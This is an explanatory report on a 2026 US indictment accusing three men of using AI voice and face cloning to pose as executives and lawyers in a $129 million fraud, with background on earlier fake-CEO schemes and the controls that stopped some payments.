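# The $129 million AI executive impersonation case: United States v. Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit

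## What the indictment says and how to read it

In United States v. Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit, federal prosecutors in Manhattan accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of using AI to pose as chief executives and lawyers and of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. The charges are wire fraud, money laundering, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The alleged conspiracy ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), which drew on the indictment. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the unsealing of the indictment on 5 November 2026 in a press release, the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). By then authorities in Spain and Britain had arrested all three men, and the United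 States was seeking their extradition. No trial jury has heard the evidence, so every account of what the men did is still an allegation.

The alleged crime is executive impersonation fraud, also called CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a company's chief executive or another senior person to make an employee send money. Fraudsters did this for years without AI, using only email and the telephone. Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, so a cloned voice on a phone call is one kind of deepfake. Miller (2026), in *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*, used both terms for the alleged method. Fake faces seem to have been used less than cloned voices, since Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*,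 reported that prosecutors describe AI-generated voices and, "in some cases", faces.

### The three defendants

Soall is 41. ABC News reported that he lived in Marbella, Spain, and the United Kingdom. Prosecutors list two aliases for him, "Seba Clarke" and "Rocky Balboa". They allege that he usually played the lawyers, Greig (2026) reported in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* for the cybersecurity news site The Record.

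Hazan, 54, of Israel, has the most alleged aliases: "Superman Cash", "Impossible Mission", "Fat Boy" and "Ron". Prosecutors accuse him mainly of laundering the proceeds. He was convicted in a bank fraud conspiracy case in the same courthouse in 2008. Edelson also found British company records that name Hazan as a former director of Get Media Services, an information technology consultancy that was registered in 2020 and dissolved about a year later, in 2021. The records list a Tel Aviv address for him.

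Sheetrit is 42, of Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and the US Department of Justice lists no alias for him. He is the only one of the three with much of a public career. Edelson describes him as the founder and chief executive of Over The Top SEO, a digital marketing company. (SEO is search engine optimisation, or getting websites to rank higher in search results.) In March 2026 the company announced a division to help clients show up in the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This was an ordinary service for a marketing firm to sell at the time, and it is not evidence that anyone there cloned a voice.

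The aliases are allegations too. Prosecutors write "a/k/a" ("also known as") when they believe a name in messages or account records belongs to a defendant. If Hazan's lawyers dispute that he was "Superman Cash", the government will have to show that he was.

Reports disagree about the defendants' citizenship. Greig calls Soall Spanish, while The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes him as a dual Spanish-British national and Sheetrit as a dual Israeli-Emirati national. Prosecutors called the men "foreign nationals" and gave their places of residence. The most likely explanation is that some reporters inferred citizenship from residence. The Emirati claim is especially doubtful because the Emirates grant citizenship to very few foreigners, and Edelson, who writes for an Israeli outlet, says only that Sheetrit also lives there.

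### What a grand jury decides

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, which in the federal system is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens. They hear only the prosecution's evidence. No judge presides, defence lawyers may not attend, and the prosecutor has no constitutional duty to present evidence that favours the accused. To indict, at least 12 jurors must find probable cause, which means a reasonable basis to believe that the person committed the crime. Grand juries seldom refuse. A conviction at trial requires all 12 jurors to agree that the charge has been proved beyond reasonable doubt, which is a far higher standard.

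The indictment is good evidence of what the government believes and intends to prove, but rather weak evidence that the events happened. The three men are presumed innocent and don't have to prove anything. If the government's evidence falls short, they must be acquitted, even if they call no witnesses. Hazan's earlier conviction does not change this. Federal rules of evidence bar prosecutors from using an old crime to argue that a defendant is the sort of person who commits new ones, though a judge may admit it for a narrower purpose, such as showing knowledge or intent. The presumption of innocence binds the court but not the press, and Greig's headline calls the men "scammers" although no jury has found that they are.

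Sealing explains why the public learned of the case so late. A judge may order an indictment kept secret until a defendant is in custody, since a suspect who reads about the charges can flee or move money. Unsealing makes the indictment public but does not make its allegations any stronger. An unrelated Connecticut case shows the usual order of events. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment Charges Dubai Resident with Fraud, Money Laundering, and Identity Theft Offenses* reports that a grand jury returned the indictment on 20 August 2025. The defendant was arrested in Barcelona on 15 September, and prosecutors announced the charges only after the arrest.

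In the Manhattan case, about twenty weeks passed between the first arrest, on 17 June 2026, and the announcement. Prosecutors had a reason to wait, since news of Soall's arrest could have warned the other two men, the last of whom was free until 7 September. The date of the grand jury's vote cannot be inferred from the arrests, because the United States can ask another country to arrest someone based on a criminal complaint, a sworn statement that a judge approves without a grand jury, and obtain the indictment afterwards.

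### The indictment, the release and the press

Three kinds of source describe the accusation. The indictment deserves the most trust because the grand jurors approved its text, and prosecutors cannot widen its charges at trial without going back to a grand jury. The press release comes second. The prosecutors' office wrote it, so it is reliable on what the government alleges, but it was written for publicity and mixes the allegations with statements from officials. Press reports come third, except those by reporters who read the indictment and passed on details that the release lacks.

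The prosecutors' release dates the conspiracy from 2024 to 2026. Greig repeated those dates, as did Li (2026) in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, an article in the American Bar Association's magazine. ABC News, drawing on the indictment, gave a narrower span of July 2024 to February 2026. The two versions are compatible, but the narrower one is more useful because it can be compared with what voice-cloning tools could do in particular months.

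Even so, the months are probably approximate. Federal prosecutors deliberately draft dates loosely. The first count in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Shan Anand* (2025), an unrelated cheque fraud case from the same office, covers a period "from at least in or about March 2020". Courts generally accept proof of a date reasonably close to the one charged. If the Soall indictment follows the same practice, July 2024 is the earliest date by which prosecutors are confident the conspiracy existed, and it may have started before then.

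Where press reports conflict with the US Department of Justice's release, the release should take precedence. The Jerusalem Post dated Soall's arrest to 17 July and Hazan's to 7 September. The release gives 17 June for Soall, 5 August for Hazan and 7 September for Sheetrit. The newspaper seems to have got the month wrong for Soall and used Sheetrit's date for Hazan.

Compression does more damage than slips of that kind. According to Edelson's account of the indictment, Hazan boasted that he had laundered money since 1994 and that he had laundered more than $400 million in the previous three years alone. Greig merged the two claims into $400 million since 1994, which spreads the same sum over three decades and makes a much smaller operation of it. (Either way it is a boast, and a man advertising his services to criminals has reason to exaggerate.)

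The headline sum also varies. Prosecutors wrote "$129 million" in the title of their release and "more than $100 million" in its first paragraph. Greig's headline uses the lower figure, and Li's rounds the higher one up to $130 million. All of these figures come from a single government total, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Li's article, for example, cites a story in *The Guardian* and the prosecutors' own announcement.

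### "Super intelligence"

In the release, prosecutors accuse the men of a scheme to use "super intelligence ('SI')" to defraud companies. This is an odd name for the technology. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the term, usually written as one word, typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. One technology executive she interviewed defined it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Imitating a chief executive on the telephone does not require such an intellect, and prosecutors do not allege that the defendants had one.

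The term "super intelligence" came from the White House. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to use the new name in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

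The order renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" but, as Giella reports, kept the existing federal definition. That definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. It includes spam filters and, on any natural reading, programs that predict how a given person would sound reading a given sentence. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, but the prosecutors made their announcement well within that period, when "SI" in a federal document meant AI.

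Within a week, on 6 October, the acting Deputy Attorney General, Trent McCotter, passed the instruction to Justice Department staff in a memo, telling them to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in public communications and official records "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Goudsward (2026), who saw the memo for Reuters, reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* that it also covers court filings "when appropriate". The Manhattan release followed thirty days later. In the same week the department launched a unit called the Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Bonk (2026) in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The wording in the Soall case therefore follows department policy and doesn't show how advanced the defendants' tools were. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*,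 notes that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate even for the government's own systems.

Most reporters changed "SI" back to "AI". The US Attorney, Jamie McDonald, said in the release that "SI technology offers tremendous potential". ABC News began the quotation after the first two words, writing that AI technology "offers tremendous potential". Greig treated another of McDonald's sentences similarly, putting "artificial intelligence" in his own words just before the quoted part. Neither outlet misled readers about the substance. But a reader who searches government documents for "artificial intelligence" may miss this case, while a search for "superintelligence" will return it alongside papers on machines more intelligent than humans.

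The indictment may not use the prosecutors' new term, "SI". If the grand jury voted before the end of September, it almost certainly approved a text that said "artificial intelligence", and the press office added "SI" afterwards. Later filings could use either term. The executive order binds only executive agencies, and Giella found that some of them, including the State Department and the Department of Energy, still use both terms on their websites. Judges and defence lawyers can still write "AI", so a trial jury might hear two names for the same software.

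## Fake-executive fraud before July 2024

Executive impersonation fraud was almost twenty years old when the alleged Soall conspiracy began. The French call it *fraude au président*, or fake president fraud, and a French prosecutor credited Gilbert Chikli, a French-Israeli con man who worked mainly by telephone, with inventing it.

### Gilbert Chikli's calls and the masked minister

In 2005 and 2006 Chikli and his accomplices targeted 33 banks and companies, including HSBC, Accenture and Alstom. The Local reported that a former director at the bank Crédit Lyonnais described her part at his trial. A man rang her, said he was the bank's president and told her to obey a secret service agent who would call her. The "agent" then said he was investigating money laundering and terrorism and needed money to break up a criminal network. She gave a million euros to a stranger in the bathroom of a Paris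 bar. The prosecutor, Alice Cherif, said Chikli flattered his targets by telling them he had chosen them for a mission, then isolated them by forbidding them to tell colleagues or family.

The second caller, the supposed agent, carried out most of the deception. The fake president had to be convincing for only one short call, and the bank director had never met the agent, so she couldn't tell if his voice was wrong. Chikli needed fluent French, some knowledge of the company and a lot of nerve. "Either you have the gift or you don't," he told French television in 2010. He doesn't seem to have imitated any particular president's voice.

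Accounts of the sum differ, mainly because the victims got much of it back. The Local reported that Chikli took €60.5 million and that the victims later recovered €52.6 million. The BBC's *The 'bogus boss' email scam costing firms millions* gives the difference, €7.9 million. *Fake CEOs steal millions from global companies* (2016), an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, puts the loss at €6.1 million. Most of the 52 employees who fell for the calls lost their jobs, according to Cherif.

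Israel extradited Chikli to France in 2008. By his own account, he chartered a private plane back to Israel the next year. In May 2015, a French court sentenced him in his absence to seven years in prison.

His next known fraud used video. He and a partner, Anthony Lasarevitsch, asked rich and powerful people for money in the name of Jean-Yves Le Drian, who was then France's defence minister. One of the fraudsters appeared on video calls in a silicone mask of Le Drian, Monaco Tribune (2020) reported, sitting behind a fake official desk with flags and a portrait of President François Hollande. The Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç believed he was paying a ransom for journalists held hostage in Syria. Of more than 150 people the gang approached, three paid, and Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil get jail* (2020) gives their total loss as some €55 million.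 (Monaco Tribune's figures for Kıraç and the Aga Khan alone add up to €67 million, so it may have counted transfers that banks later stopped, or got a number wrong.)

This impostor had to look and sound like a well-known man while answering questions, and nearly all the targets refused him. According to Oxygen, Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, noticed a mistake unrelated to the caller's mask. The caller addressed him with the formal *vous*, but the real Le Drian was a friend and would have said *tu*.

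Both men denied the charges. A Paris court convicted them in March 2020, sentencing Chikli to 11 years in prison and fining him €2 million, according to the BBC's *Le Drian case*. That September, an appeal court cut his sentence to 10 years and upheld Lasarevitsch's seven-year sentence.

### The Netanya indictment

Others imitated Chikli. In November 2015 Israeli police began secretly filming inside an office in Netanya, a coastal city with many French immigrants. They raided it in May 2016. Police told the Associated Press that the eight suspects called employees of large European companies, posed as top executives and persuaded them to transfer money.

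On 8 June 2016, Israel's state prosecutor indicted four immigrants from France over losses of about €9.1 million, or just over $10 million. Ynetnews' *Israel indicts French immigrants in €9.1 million scam* lists the five companies that lost money: the electronics retailers Media Markt and Eldi, the supermarket chain Cora, the perfume chain ICI Paris XL, and Intergamma, which owns Dutch hardware stores.

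The charges in what the press called a fake-CEO case describe something closer to invoice fraud. Prosecutors alleged that the men collected the names of employees and details of what each company owed its vendors, NBC Bay Area reported. They then posed as those vendors, using forged documents and fake email addresses, according to DW's *Israel targets fraud of European businesses* (2016). In one of the larger examples in The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel*, someone posing as a Chanel employee got ICI Paris XL to send almost $6.2 million to a Bulgarian bank account. In another, the impostor posed as the chief executive of a vendor, the confectionery company Mars. The target was a supermarket chain that owed Mars nearly $365,000 and whose accounts staff probably wouldn't have known the executive's voice.

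The men allegedly needed accurate information and good paperwork more than acting ability. They seem not to have used a fake lawyer or demanded secrecy, since a company needs no special reason to pay a real debt. One suspect had confessed, according to his lawyer, while other lawyers said their clients were innocent. This is the prosecutors' version, because coverage largely stopped at the indictment.

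### The false lawyer and the secret acquisition

By 2014, fraudsters had a better story for getting an employee to pay for something unexpected. The clearest record of it is *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017), an insurance dispute in the same Manhattan federal court where prosecutors have now charged Soall. The judge set out the fraud hour by hour.

Medidata provides online services for clinical trials. In the summer of 2014 it told its finance staff that it might acquire another company and that they should be ready to help with urgent transactions. On 16 September an employee in accounts payable received an email that appeared to come from Medidata's president, with his name, email address and photograph. The email said that an acquisition was nearly complete and strictly confidential, and that a lawyer named Michael Meyer would contact her. "Meyer" phoned her the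 same day and demanded a wire transfer.

She told him she needed an email from the president and the approval of two senior colleagues. All three then received an email, apparently from the president, asking them to process the payment. The colleagues approved it in the bank's online system, and $4,770,226 left the account. Dual approval failed because everyone relied on the same forged sender. Two days later "Meyer" asked for a second transfer, and one of the approvers noticed an odd address in the "Reply To" field. The staff wrote to the real president, who had not requested either transfer.

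The forger had to make an email display a false sender, and either the forger or an accomplice had to sound like a lawyer on the telephone, but nobody had to sound like the president. The court did not identify the thief. Medidata's insurer refused to pay, arguing in part that employees had authorised the transfer themselves, but the judge ruled for Medidata in July 2017.

The BBC described a very similar attack on Etna Industrie, a French equipment maker with 50 employees. A caller told the accountant to expect an email from the company's president about a very confidential transaction. The email claimed that Etna was buying a company in Cyprus and that a consultant working with a lawyer would call with instructions. The accountant received about ten emails and three or four calls between nine and ten in the morning, and before noon she had authorised €500,000 in transfers. Banks held up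 all but €100,000. A French court found the bank at fault for the transfer that went through, and Etna got the money back, though the bank appealed.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, found the same pattern as in these two cases in a 2018 investigation. It examined nine companies that had lost nearly $100 million between them, some to fake executives and others to fraudsters who had hacked a supplier's email. According to the law firm Hunton, the emails in every fake-executive fraud told staff to work with a bogus outside attorney. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, explains that the fraudsters generally used the names of real law firms and lawyers and stressed the need for confidentiality. Fake lawyers and demands for secrecy were therefore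 standard in these frauds well before anyone reported a cloned voice.

The lawyer serves the same purpose as Chikli's secret agent. He is a stranger, so the employee can't compare his voice with one they remember, and his profession makes the secrecy seem normal. Prosecutors allege that Soall usually played the lawyer.

### Three frauds attributed to AI

The first widely reported case came in March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reported that he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The fraudsters rang again to say the parent company had reimbursed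 him, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then he was suspicious, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

The evidence that the callers used AI is thin. It rests on the opinion of Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, who believed they had used commercial voice-generating software. Kirsch had copied his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real. His test showed that the method was possible, but a good human mimic could also have imitated a slight German accent by phone. The police inquiry ended, and Kirsch said investigators had identified no suspects. The money moved from Hungary to Mexico and other places, and the insurer covered the whole claim.

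A far larger fraud followed on 15 January 2020. A branch manager received a call from someone who sounded like the director of his company, along with emails that seemed to come from the same man. The caller said that the company was about to buy another business and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner would coordinate the purchase. "Zelner" emailed the manager a letter of authorisation from the director, and the manager transferred $35 million to several accounts.

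This account comes from the US Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021), in which American lawyers asked a court to help the United Arab Emirates obtain bank records. Dubai prosecutors investigating the laundering believed it involved at least 17 people. They had traced about $416,000 of the money to two accounts in the United States. The AI Incident Database's *Centennial Bank* places the victim in Hong Kong, at an unnamed Japanese firm, and calls him a "bank manager". This is probably a misreading of "branch manager", since the American lawyers never describe his employer as a bank.

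The application has one sentence on AI, which says Emirati investigators found that the fraudsters had imitated the director with "deep voice" technology. This is better evidence than an insurer's guess because the investigators had access to suspects and bank records. But the American lawyers were only relaying the finding, and they named no software and provided no recording or expert analysis to support it.

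The use of AI is much better established in the case of Arup, a London-based engineering firm. In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. He was suspicious at first, but Fortune (2024) reported that he put his doubts aside after joining a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters, according to Business Insider.

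Hong Kong police announced in February 2024 that everyone else in the meeting had been a deepfake, and Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", as Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reported. No court has tested the evidence. Police had made no arrests by May 2024, and AARP described the money as still lost that spring.

Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said that the fraudsters prepared the fakes in advance, using video and audio of the executives from YouTube, and that the fakes involved no dialogue with the victim, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. Many retellings give the impression that the employee chatted with the fake colleagues. The impostors had to make convincing recordings and keep the employee from asking them anything, whereas Chikli's man in the silicone mask could hold a conversation.

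### What had changed by mid-2024

The story told to the employee had barely changed. The 2020 call followed the Medidata fraud almost step for step, with an acquisition, a lawyer to handle the payment and confirmation emails that appeared to come from senior executives. The Arup message also opened with a secret transaction, though no lawyer has been reported in that case.

The main difference between 2014 and 2020 is that the fake executive now spoke to the employee. A voice matters most when the employee knows the executive. In the frauds that the SEC examined, the targets were typically mid-level staff who rarely dealt with the executive, and an email was enough to deceive them. The men who paid in 2019 and 2020 ran a company and a branch, and both trusted the call because they recognised the voice. If the voices were cloned, the technology had made it worthwhile to call senior people,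 who can move larger sums with fewer questions.

Large thefts did not require AI, though. The American company Ubiquiti Networks admitted wiring $39.1 million to fraudsters in 2015. In February 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced eight arrests in a Franco-Israeli network that had taken more than €38 million by posing as senior staff, according to OCCRP's *Police Dismantle Franco-Israeli Crime Network Behind Theft of €38 Million* (2023). Reports of both cases describe ordinary impersonation without AI, and both sums are larger than Arup's loss.

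These cases provide weaker evidence that live imitation had become cheap. Kirsch's experiment suggests that copying a voice cost little even in 2019, but a fraudster who could produce a prepared sentence in a copied voice could not necessarily use that voice to answer an employee's questions. Only the telephone frauds of 2019 and 2020 seem to have involved a live conversation with the supposed executive, and the evidence for AI is weakest in those two cases.

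## How the calls and transfers worked, July 2024 to February 2026

In October 2024, three months into the alleged conspiracy, an employee at a large New York investment firm received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief executive. The sender wanted to bring the employee "into a deal we're working on" and said the companies behind it required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee was also told to contact a lawyer at a prominent law firm who was supposedly handling the deal. Edelson, who describes the attempt in his report on the indictment, writes that both were impostors and the deal did not exist. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

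The attempt included most of the steps that prosecutors call typical, which McClallen (2026) lists in *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*. Typically, someone posed as the chief executive and asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction, using AI to mimic the executive's voice or image in calls. The false executive then referred the employee to supposed lawyers at a large international firm, who were also members of the group. One of them told the employee where to wire the money.

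Edelson does not mention a call from the imitated chief executive in the New York example, so the employee may have authorised $2.85 million after only a written message and contact with a false lawyer. If so, the attempt needed no AI. The Medidata theft of 2014, which worked in much the same way, didn't need it either. Some of the $129 million may also not have depended on a cloned voice.

### An employee who could move money

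Prosecutors say the group targeted employees with authority to transfer large sums, according to Edelson. The group often targeted accounting staff, according to the Associated Press story *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), published by ABC News, and Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026).

Greig describes these employees as "lower-level", while the US Attorney, Jamie McDonald, said the men deceived "corporate executives". Both may be right, since a finance director and an accounts clerk can each have the power to send a payment, and a scheme of the alleged size probably reached both.

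Accounts staff suit this fraud because they have access to money and are used to making payments on other people's instructions, so an order from above to pay a stranger isn't odd in itself. In a big company, many will have heard the chief executive only at staff meetings or in videos. They may recognise the voice, but they aren't used to phoning him or her, and an employee who is shy of bothering the chief executive is unlikely to make the call that would expose the fraud.

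The group targeted thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press story. Even 2,000 companies in 20 months would mean 100 a month, or about five every working day. It would take a large staff to prepare a cloned voice and a well-briefed lawyer for each of them. More likely, the group sent out first messages in bulk and saved the calls for employees who replied. ("Targeted" may also mean very little here, perhaps a single email that nobody answered.)

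### The message and the nondisclosure agreement

The first contact was usually an email in the chief executive's name that asked for help with a confidential financial transaction, the Associated Press reported. The secrecy was meant to stop an employee who found the email strange from showing it to a colleague. Fraudsters had used this story for at least a decade.

The New York message asked for a signed nondisclosure agreement, which the older frauds had not done. The forged email at Medidata, for example, only described the acquisition as confidential. An employee who signs an agreement has made a promise, and may fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking it. The message also presented the agreement as a demand from the companies in the deal, so the chief executive seemed to be passing on their condition. The demand would have looked ordinary at an investment firm, where staff often sign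 such agreements before they see the papers for a real acquisition.

A genuine agreement would rarely stop an employee from confirming the request with the chief executive in person or asking the company's own lawyers. But the employee had to work that out alone, while trying to help someone they believed was the chief executive.

Edelson reports that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before arranging a call. A customer uploads a document and enters the recipient's email address, and the service emails the recipient a link to read and sign it. The service doesn't generally confirm that a customer who enters a chief executive's name is that executive. Because the email comes from DocuSign, it tends to pass the filters that catch forged senders, and staff who check the sender's address will find a genuine one. It also lacks the sort of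 clue that gave away the Medidata fraud, an odd address in the "Reply To" field.

Sending the nondisclosure agreement through DocuSign would make sense, though Edelson does not say that the New York one arrived that way. A signature would also help the fraudsters, because the service tells the sender when the recipient has signed, and an employee who has signed a secrecy agreement without asking anyone about it is a good target for a phone call.

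### The chief executive's call

A phone or video call followed the written message, and in it the group allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. Talking to the supposed sender is a sensible way for an employee to check a suspicious email, but here the fraudsters offered that conversation themselves.

The call could reassure the employee without confirming anything, because both the message and the voice on the call came from the fraudsters. In a call-back check, the employee reaches the real executive by ringing a number the company already held.

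Prosecutors have given few details of the calls. Their release does not name the software or explain how the imitation worked, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out. It is therefore unclear whether the false executives could answer unexpected questions or only deliver prepared lines, as the fakes in the Arup meeting did. Under the alleged method, the false chief executive only had to vouch for the deal and name the lawyer. That takes a minute or two, and the caller could plausibly hang up by claiming to be busy. The lawyer could then answer any questions.

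It is also unclear who ran the imitation. The release attributes the use of AI to impersonate executives to the three defendants and their co-conspirators as a group. It says that Soall mainly played lawyers and alleges that Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds. The person who produced the chief executives' voices may be one of the three or someone prosecutors have not named.

### Soall and the "Lawyer Call" script

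According to the release, the false chief executive directed the employee to contact the lawyer, rather than putting the lawyer on the line himself. This probably helped the deception, because a person who contacts an outside professional feels that they are checking the story for themselves. The check fails if the phone number or email address came from the false executive, as it presumably did. An employee who looked up the law firm's switchboard number and asked for the lawyer by name would have reached either the real lawyer or a receptionist who did not know about the deal.

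Large international law firms suit this purpose because they handle confidential acquisitions and employ so many lawyers that an unfamiliar name raises no suspicion. McDonald said that the defendants impersonated "real people". If those people included the lawyers, an employee who searched for the name online would have found a genuine profile on the firm's website, possibly with a photograph, and been reassured.

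Soall mainly posed as lawyers from the United Kingdom. A British lawyer makes the sham deal look international, which helps explain why the money should go to a bank abroad. He is also harder for an American employee to judge. Someone in the accounts department of a Missouri hospital system may know roughly how an American corporate lawyer talks, but probably has little idea how a London one does.

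Reports disagree about whether the lawyers' voices were artificial too. Greig writes that the men used AI to make themselves look and sound like the lawyers. The release's general summary also says that the group used AI to impersonate the voices or images of executives and attorneys. But its step-by-step account mentions AI only for the chief executive's calls and says only that the group would "also impersonate those lawyers". Cloning a voice that the employee had never heard would achieve little. On a video call, a false face would be more useful, because the employee could compare it with the photograph on the law firm's website.

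The main evidence prosecutors have described of Soall's role suggests ordinary acting in his own voice, which would not require software. They say he had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which he used "to make himself seem like a real attorney", according to the release quoted by the Associated Press. The script is potentially strong evidence against Soall, since handwriting can tie a page to a person, but it does not show whether anyone cloned a voice.

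According to Bot Mutiny and Woollacott, the script included language meant to persuade employees not to discuss the communications with colleagues. By then, an employee might already have heard from the chief executive that the matter was secret and signed a confidentiality agreement. The lawyer had reason to repeat the message because he spoke to the employee closest to the time of payment, when second thoughts are most likely. At Medidata, the employee insisted on involving two colleagues, one of whom later spotted the fraud. Soall's alleged script seems designed to keep an employee like her from consulting colleagues. A warning from a lawyer also sounds like legal advice, though a real lawyer for another party would have no legitimate reason to tell a company's staff to hide a payment from their finance department.

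### The payment instruction and the operations department

According to the release, a false lawyer finally told the employee to wire a large sum to a particular account. The supposed chief executive may never have mentioned a bank. This division of labour left the employee with little to compare, because the executive had vouched for the deal, the lawyer had supplied the account details, and nobody else in the company knew what the right account would be. An accounts department can check a regular supplier's new bank details against the old ones, but a secret acquisition has no earlier details to check.

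The fraud was also hard for the banks to detect. The employee sent the money using their own password and authority, so no one had to break into the company's systems, and the bank saw an instruction from an authorised user. The name on the receiving account offered limited protection, because American commercial law generally lets a bank that receives a wire transfer rely on the account number alone, even when the name on the order belongs to someone else, provided the bank does not know that the two conflict. A wire transfer is also hard to reverse once someone has emptied the receiving account, and the group allegedly moved money into cryptocurrency.

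In the New York attempt, the operations department still had to handle the payment after the employee authorised it. In an investment firm, this department typically processes and settles transactions that other staff have approved. The impostors had focused on persuading one person, so the operations staff probably saw only a large payment to an unfamiliar account, without a flattering message from the chief executive to explain it. They didn't need to detect a deepfake to find the payment suspicious, and they became involved without the employee having to break the promise of secrecy.

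This version of dual approval, which requires two people to approve a payment separately, is better than Medidata's, where the approvers had also received the forged email. A second approval is worth much more when the second person has heard nothing from the supposed chief executive.

Still, one success is weak evidence of how often such a control works. The alleged victims include a bank and a mutual fund company, and such businesses normally have rules about who may release a payment. Either their staff bypassed the rules or the second approver also believed the story.

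### The six itemised losses

Prosecutors list the loss at each of six companies, which they identify by industry and headquarters location. ABC News attributes the same figures to the indictment.

| Victim company | Headquarters | Alleged loss |
|---|---|---:|
| Financial technology company | United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company | Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system | Missouri | $4,829,580 |
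| Mutual fund company | Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system | California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank | Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| **Total** | | **$31,943,796** |

The British company accounts for more than a third of the total. The other five lost between $2.7 million and $5.2 million each, and the payment the New York firm stopped would have been near the bottom of that range. The companies have little in common except that each could send millions of dollars on short notice. A business with large regular bills, such as a hospital system or a pet food maker, can pay a few million dollars without anyone outside the accounts department noticing.

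None of the sums is round. A fraudster may choose an amount that looks calculated, or some payments may have been in pounds or euros, which prosecutors then converted into dollars. A company's figure may also combine several transfers, as happened at Arup, where one employee made 15. The table therefore shows what each company allegedly lost, which could be more than any employee sent at one time.

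The descriptions are too loose to identify a victim safely. Missouri and California each have several hospital systems, and a system with its headquarters in one state may have made the payment from an office in another. Companies' own disclosures could provide better evidence. Listed companies sometimes report large frauds to investors, as Ubiquiti did in 2015, and nonprofit hospital systems must disclose any significant theft of their assets in a public annual tax return. A filing that gave the same amount as the indictment would be strong evidence. Naming a company only because it fits the industry and the state could easily accuse the wrong finance staff of a mistake.

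### The other $97 million

The six losses are about a quarter of the $129 million, leaving roughly $97 million. ABC News reports that the indictment lists the six "among other victims", and according to the release, victims were across the United States and the world. Neither gives the number of companies that paid.

The six losses average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, there would be about 18 more of them. But prosecutors may have listed the six largest losses. In that case, no other company lost more than the Rhode Island bank, and it would take at least 37 more victims to reach the total. The number could also be smaller than 18 if prosecutors left out some very large losses, for example to protect a victim's identity.

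On either of the first two estimates, only a small percentage of the thousands of companies the group allegedly targeted sent any money. The gang that impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian had about the same success rate, receiving three payments after targeting more than 150 people. The fraud could have been profitable even if AI did not make the story much more persuasive, because with thousands of targets and an average loss of several million dollars, a success rate of one or two per cent would be enough.

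The US Department of Justice release gives two consistent totals, "more than $100 million" and "more than $129 million". The lower figure is probably a round minimum for readers who stop after the opening paragraph. The higher one is more useful because it introduces the itemised losses and so appears to come from adding up payments. McDonald put the total at "approximately $129 million", which suggests that the true sum is only slightly higher. The "more than $120 million" in McClallen's opening sentence seems to be his own rounding.

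The $129 million is what the group allegedly stole, so it should not include the $2.85 million that never left the New York firm. The victims' final losses may be smaller, because banks and courts recovered much of the money in some earlier frauds of this kind, including most of what Chikli took. The release does not say whether anyone has recovered money in this case. The total could rise if other companies that believe they were victims come forward, as the FBI has asked them to do.

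## What voice and face cloning could do from 2024 to 2026

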